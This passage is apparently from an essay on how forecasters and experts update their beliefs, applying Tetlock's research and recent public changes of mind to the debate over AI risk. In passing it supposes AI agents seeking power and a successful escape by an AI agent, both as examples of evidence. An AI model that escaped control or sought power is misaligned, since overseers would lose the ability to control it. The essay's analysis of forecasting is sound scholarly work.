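If the expert makes two such forecasts, and the first is right and the second wrong, the evidence cancels out and confidence should return to 80%. A hedgehog who moved by these percentages would end at about 88%, more confident than at the start, while a fox would end at about 75%. A hedgehog who kept updating this way over a career could become almost certain, even with a mediocre record.

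Experts also tended to state their odds as if their own view were certainly correct. In the example, the expert should give the event a 68% chance (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%), but many would say 80%. The same habit could make very low estimates of AI risk too low. A skeptic whose own view implies a 0.1% risk, but who sees a 1% chance that the concerned group is right that the risk is 25%, should say about 0.35%. Some skeptics may already have adjusted for this, but Tetlock's experts seldom did so without prompting.

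Memory makes the problem worse, because many of the experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, another review of the book, repeats Tetlock's point that it is hard to convince people they were wrong if they remember being right. Published forecasts, such as those from FRI's tournament, at least keep people from misremembering what they predicted.

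Some of the shortfall is reasonable, because the details of what happened are evidence as well as the outcome. Someone who had expected Communist hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the coup of August 1991, which failed within days. A failed coup is weaker evidence against that view than a decade with no coup attempt would have been. But such details should also make experts more cautious about the predictions they got right, and hedgehogs were cautious mainly about the ones they got wrong.

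### The defenses in arguments about AI

LeCompte lists seven defenses that Tetlock's experts used after a failed forecast. They said that the test was flawed, that an unlikely outside shock had intervened, that the event had almost happened, or that only the timing was off. Others were that the future is hopelessly unpredictable, that they had made the right mistake, or that they had been unlucky. People on both sides of the AI debate have said similar things, sometimes with good reason.

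The timing defense is common. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an AI skeptic, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 appeared. In November 2024 he wrote that news reports of smaller gains from larger models confirmed his warnings about diminishing returns, but AI has improved a great deal since then too.

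Either man could still turn out to be right in the long run, but readers can't check a claim that only the timing was wrong unless it comes with a new date. *AI 2027* gave one by recalculating the date of its scenario's takeoff after grading its predictions for 2025.

"It almost happened" can also be a good argument. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who had predicted gold that year was only narrowly wrong, and AI reached gold a year later. The near miss should also have worried the superforecasters, who had thought gold by 2025 very unlikely. Collins describes a useful test of whether people make this argument sincerely, which is whether they give their rivals the same credit for near misses. Tetlock's experts often asked for credit for their own, but almost none thought their rivals deserved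 it.

People who object to the test itself may also be right. Good Judgment complained about FRI's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, and FRI partly accepts the complaint. In such cases the best response is a better test. The economist Bryan Caplan ran one in 2023 after GPT-4 got an A on his midterm exam. Critics suspected that the exam had been in GPT-4's training data, so Caplan gave it a new exam, on which it also got an A.

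Blaming a missed prediction on an outside shock is more respectable if forecasters named the shock in advance. Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slowed development, so a miss won't count against them if governments or companies do slow it. This condition is fair, but it makes the forecast harder to test, since people may disagree about whether a two-week pause in training is a slowdown.

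OpenAI offered a version of the "right mistake" defense in 2019, when it withheld its largest GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It said at the time that it wasn't sure the decision was right, but that researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish. Because OpenAI gave this reason at the start, it wasn't an excuse made up afterwards. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. But its reason for caution would have applied even if the danger never appeared, so it is little evidence of how likely the danger was.

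Bad luck and unpredictability are the hardest defenses to assess from a single case. One of FRI's respondents used the luck defense in advance by predicting that an AI system would beat the human benchmark by chance. Repeated results can show whether luck was the cause. Claiming that events are unpredictable also undermines the person's other forecasts. Collins notes that some of Tetlock's experts started out thinking they were good forecasters and ended up sounding as if they doubted anyone could forecast.

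Some hedgehogs also complained that the questions covered too short a period, and that their views would prove right over the long run. Tetlock answered that the hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about any long-run trend. Both camps in the AI dispute can make the same complaint about questions that resolve by 2030. Their argument is better because their dispute is about 2100, but it can't support both camps at once.

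### When people do follow the evidence

Experiments on other subjects are less discouraging. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or neither group are especially rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity but agreed on only one, which was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

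Researchers asked Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, the accuracy of political statements such as the claim that the economy does better under Democratic presidents. Participants then read evidence supporting each statement and rated it again. Each statement about one side had a matching statement about the other. The researchers had picked sources, mostly universities, that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

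| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,455 | 3,726 |
| Moved toward the evidence | 58–68% | 54–67% |
| Did not move | 11–24% | 22–35% |
| Moved away from it | 18–25% | 11–17% |
| Average movement, liberals (points) | 20.4 | 14.7 |
| Average movement, conservatives (points) | 17.7 | 12.8 |

Conservatives moved slightly less than liberals, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Political extremity also had little effect. For each standard deviation of it, people moved at most 1.5 points less on a scale from −100 to 100. So extreme views alone don't explain why the participants in the 2023 debate moved so little.

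Differences between people accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how far beliefs moved, so someone who resisted the evidence on one statement was only somewhat more likely to resist it on another. Random answers may explain some of this inconsistency, but it still counts against dividing people too neatly into open-minded and stubborn. The experiment had no comparison group that rated the statements twice without reading evidence, so part of the average rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted.

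Researchers can change their minds about their own field, too. In a 2021 study, McDiarmid and colleagues tracked psychologists' beliefs about several well-known effects before and after four large projects tried to replicate them. The psychologists updated about as much as they had predicted, though less than someone who trusted the results should have, according to a Bayesian model. Those with a personal stake in an effect did not update noticeably less. This is encouraging for FRI's method of asking people how they would react to future evidence. But nothing that happens by 2030 can measure the risk of extinction by 2100 as directly as a replication measures a disputed effect.

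Policymakers may be worse at judging evidence. The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed results from trials of development programs to policymakers, aid workers and researchers. Participants reacted more to good news than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If officials treat evidence about AI the same way, they could be quicker to accept a reassuring laboratory trial than an equally small alarming one.

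On ordinary geopolitical questions, the most accurate forecasters tend to revise often and by small amounts. Less accurate ones repeat their first answer or change it rarely and by a lot. People who follow the news closely will both make small revisions and forecast more accurately, so the pattern doesn't prove that the revisions cause the accuracy. It is also harder to apply to AI risk, because much of the news is about what AI can do and little of it bears clearly on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

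A larger change of mind is not always better. Tetlock also asked experts to imagine many detailed ways in which Canada might break up or stay together. Their probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes. Imagining a possibility in detail made it seem more likely, especially to open-minded people. Requiring the totals to add up to 1 didn't fix the problem, and the foxes ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Readers of a scenario as detailed as *AI 2027*, and forecasters who fill in conditional trees, could become more worried in the same way without having learned anything about the world.

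### Public changes of mind about AI

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became the best-known converts to concern about AI in 2023. Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but said in May that he no longer believed this. He was impressed that language models held far more knowledge than any person while using far fewer connections than a human brain, and that copies of a model could instantly share what each had learned. ChatGPT surprised Bengio, who shortened his forecast for human-level AI from decades or even a century to between five and twenty years.

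Most of this evidence was about how soon powerful AI might arrive. It made them more worried because they already thought, or came to think, that people might not be able to control AI smarter than themselves. The skeptics in FRI's debate already expected powerful AI this century, so the same evidence would have changed their views much less.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, saw the same progress and was not persuaded. All three have similar training and equally direct experience of the technology, so citing only Hinton and Bengio leaves out one of three comparable cases.

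Caplan's change of mind was narrower. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm, he bet that no AI would get As on five of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got its first A within three months, which he said had surprised him, and he lost the bet well before the deadline. He could not use any of the usual defenses, because he had agreed on the terms beforehand, the result came quickly, and he graded the exams himself. But the bet was about what AI could do, so losing it did not require him to change his view of the danger.

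Caplan has a separate bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, on whether AI will end the world by 2030. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after an extinction. Most skeptics and many concerned forecasters expect Caplan to win, so the bet tests only very short timelines.

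Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he concluded that they were close (de Neufville 2026). He cited FRI's finding of parity and the Metaculus Cup, where AI agents held five of the top ten places that August. He added that such contests are closer to exhibitions than to strict tests, so they don't prove that AI has caught up.

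De Neufville still thinks his 2025 claim was probably true at the time, so he changed his mind on that point because the technology changed. But he also gave up two more general beliefs. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, until they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He had also thought that hard-to-explain human judgment was essential to forecasting. Then he saw AI do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and one agent worked through election results in Amharic. He came to think that people often use judgment because they don't have time for analysis.

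He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has seen these systems firsthand but also has a reason to be impressed by them. His essay is about forecasting skill, and he doesn't say in it that AI has become more dangerous.

Fewer people are well known for becoming less worried about AI. Scott Alexander lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction because of the 2022 tournament, and six of FRI's concerned participants lowered theirs in 2023. Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about when AI agents would tend to seek power, argued in 2024 that many of the standard arguments for catastrophe are wrong. He thought people had applied theoretical results, including his own, to modern language models without good reason. He was still concerned about developers deliberately turning those models into agents and giving them large projects.

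These stories can't show which way opinion is moving, because people choose whether to tell them and journalists choose whether to repeat them. Suppose 100 researchers become more worried and 100 become less worried. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second say so in public, readers will hear from 50 who became more worried and 10 who became less worried. Journalists will cover a famous scientist who warns about his own invention, but they may never hear about a safety researcher who becomes less worried and just changes jobs.

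The stories also rely on people's own explanations of why they changed their minds. Tetlock's experts couldn't reliably remember their forecasts, and people may be no better at remembering their reasons. The accounts are still a useful source of ideas. Hinton, Bengio, Caplan and de Neufville all mention seeing a system do something sooner than they had expected, and none of them mentions losing a debate.

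### Conditions that may help people update

Taken together, this research and these stories suggest five conditions under which people might be more willing to change their minds. They have said beforehand what an outcome would mean. It arrives soon enough that they still remember why they cared. They see it for themselves. The news comes from someone they trust. And they can admit a mistake cheaply. The evidence for each is uneven:

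| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beforehand | Psychologists kept to their predictions. Political experts often did not. | Weak test: the virology condition came true, but a later panel's estimate was no higher. |
| Near in time | Political experts explained away recent events too. | No study has compared near outcomes with distant ones. |
| Directly observed | No clear test in the studies above. | Personal stories only. |
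| Trusted source | Bowes and colleagues used trusted sources but did not compare them with distrusted ones. | Forecasters in 2023 said that trusted peers would move them. |
| Low social cost | People made more excuses when they had to answer for a decision. | No direct test. |

The virology result is the closest thing to a test on AI risk, but it only partly meets the first condition, because the experts who said how they would react may not be the people who gave the later estimate. The result was also a test score rather than something the experts had watched an AI do.

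The evidence on social pressure comes from *‘I couldn’t have known’* (Markman and Tetlock, 2000). Participants made an investment that went badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen, so they could truthfully say they couldn't have known. Having to justify their decision made them more likely to say this and to deny responsibility.

This complicates the remedy that *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* proposes, which is reputational bets between rival schools. Such bets make the terms clear beforehand, but they also make losing more embarrassing. A well-known skeptic or safety researcher might look harder for a flaw in the test than someone who had made the same forecast anonymously. Detailed rules can limit the excuses, as they did for Caplan, but they are much harder to write for a question like whether AI seeks power.

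Another approach is to make people spell out how their beliefs fit together before the evidence arrives. Herrmann suggests in *International Security* that turning experts' theories about Korea into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how each belief affects the probability of the others, can lead to better updating. An AI forecaster who drew such a diagram would have to decide in advance whether a successful escape by an AI agent is evidence of danger, of poor security at one company, or of both.

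FRI could test several of these conditions at once with a panel like LEAP. Before a major evaluation of AI, it could ask a randomly chosen half of the panelists to state how each result would change their estimate of catastrophe. It could also randomly assign each panelist to answer publicly or anonymously. If the panelists who had committed in advance then moved further in the direction they had named, FRI could attribute the difference to the commitment. A panel that treats everyone the same way can't separate these effects, even if it repeats the questions many times.

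### Motivated reasoning or trust in peers

In the 2023 debate, each group's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Motivated reasoning could explain this, if people give their friends' opinions too much weight because they want to keep a view their friends share. But relying on trusted people could also be reasonable. A skeptic who has seen superforecasters get hundreds of questions right has a reason to follow them, and a concerned researcher may just as reasonably believe that alignment specialists know more about alignment.

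Extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence is equally ambiguous. LeCompte reports that all of Tetlock's experts held evidence against their views to a higher standard than evidence in favor, and that hedgehogs openly defended this, arguing that challenges to established knowledge deserve special scrutiny. Up to a point, probability theory supports them. Suppose a study gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer is right. If it supports a claim that a reader had given a 50% chance of being true, there is a 10% chance that the study is wrong. If the reader had given the claim only a 1% chance, that figure rises to 92%.

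This argument doesn't excuse Tetlock's hedgehogs, though. His benchmark already accounted for their prior confidence, and in most cases nobody disputed whether the event had happened. They still updated their beliefs much more after good news about their theories than after bad news. That looks like motivated reasoning. It isn't inevitable, since the psychologists in the replication study did not become more critical of replications that threatened their beliefs.

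The two explanations predict different responses when a trusted source reports unwelcome news. Someone who reasonably trusts superforecasters should raise their estimate of AI risk when superforecasters do. A motivated reasoner would follow them only when the change was welcome, and would otherwise start to question their judgment. The skeptics' best crux in 2023 was a rise in superforecasters' estimates, and the concerned group's was a fall in alignment researchers' estimates. Each group named a change that would be unwelcome to anyone attached to its view, which favors the explanation based on trust. But people gave those answers before any such news had arrived, and Tetlock's hedgehogs had also said beforehand what would change their minds.
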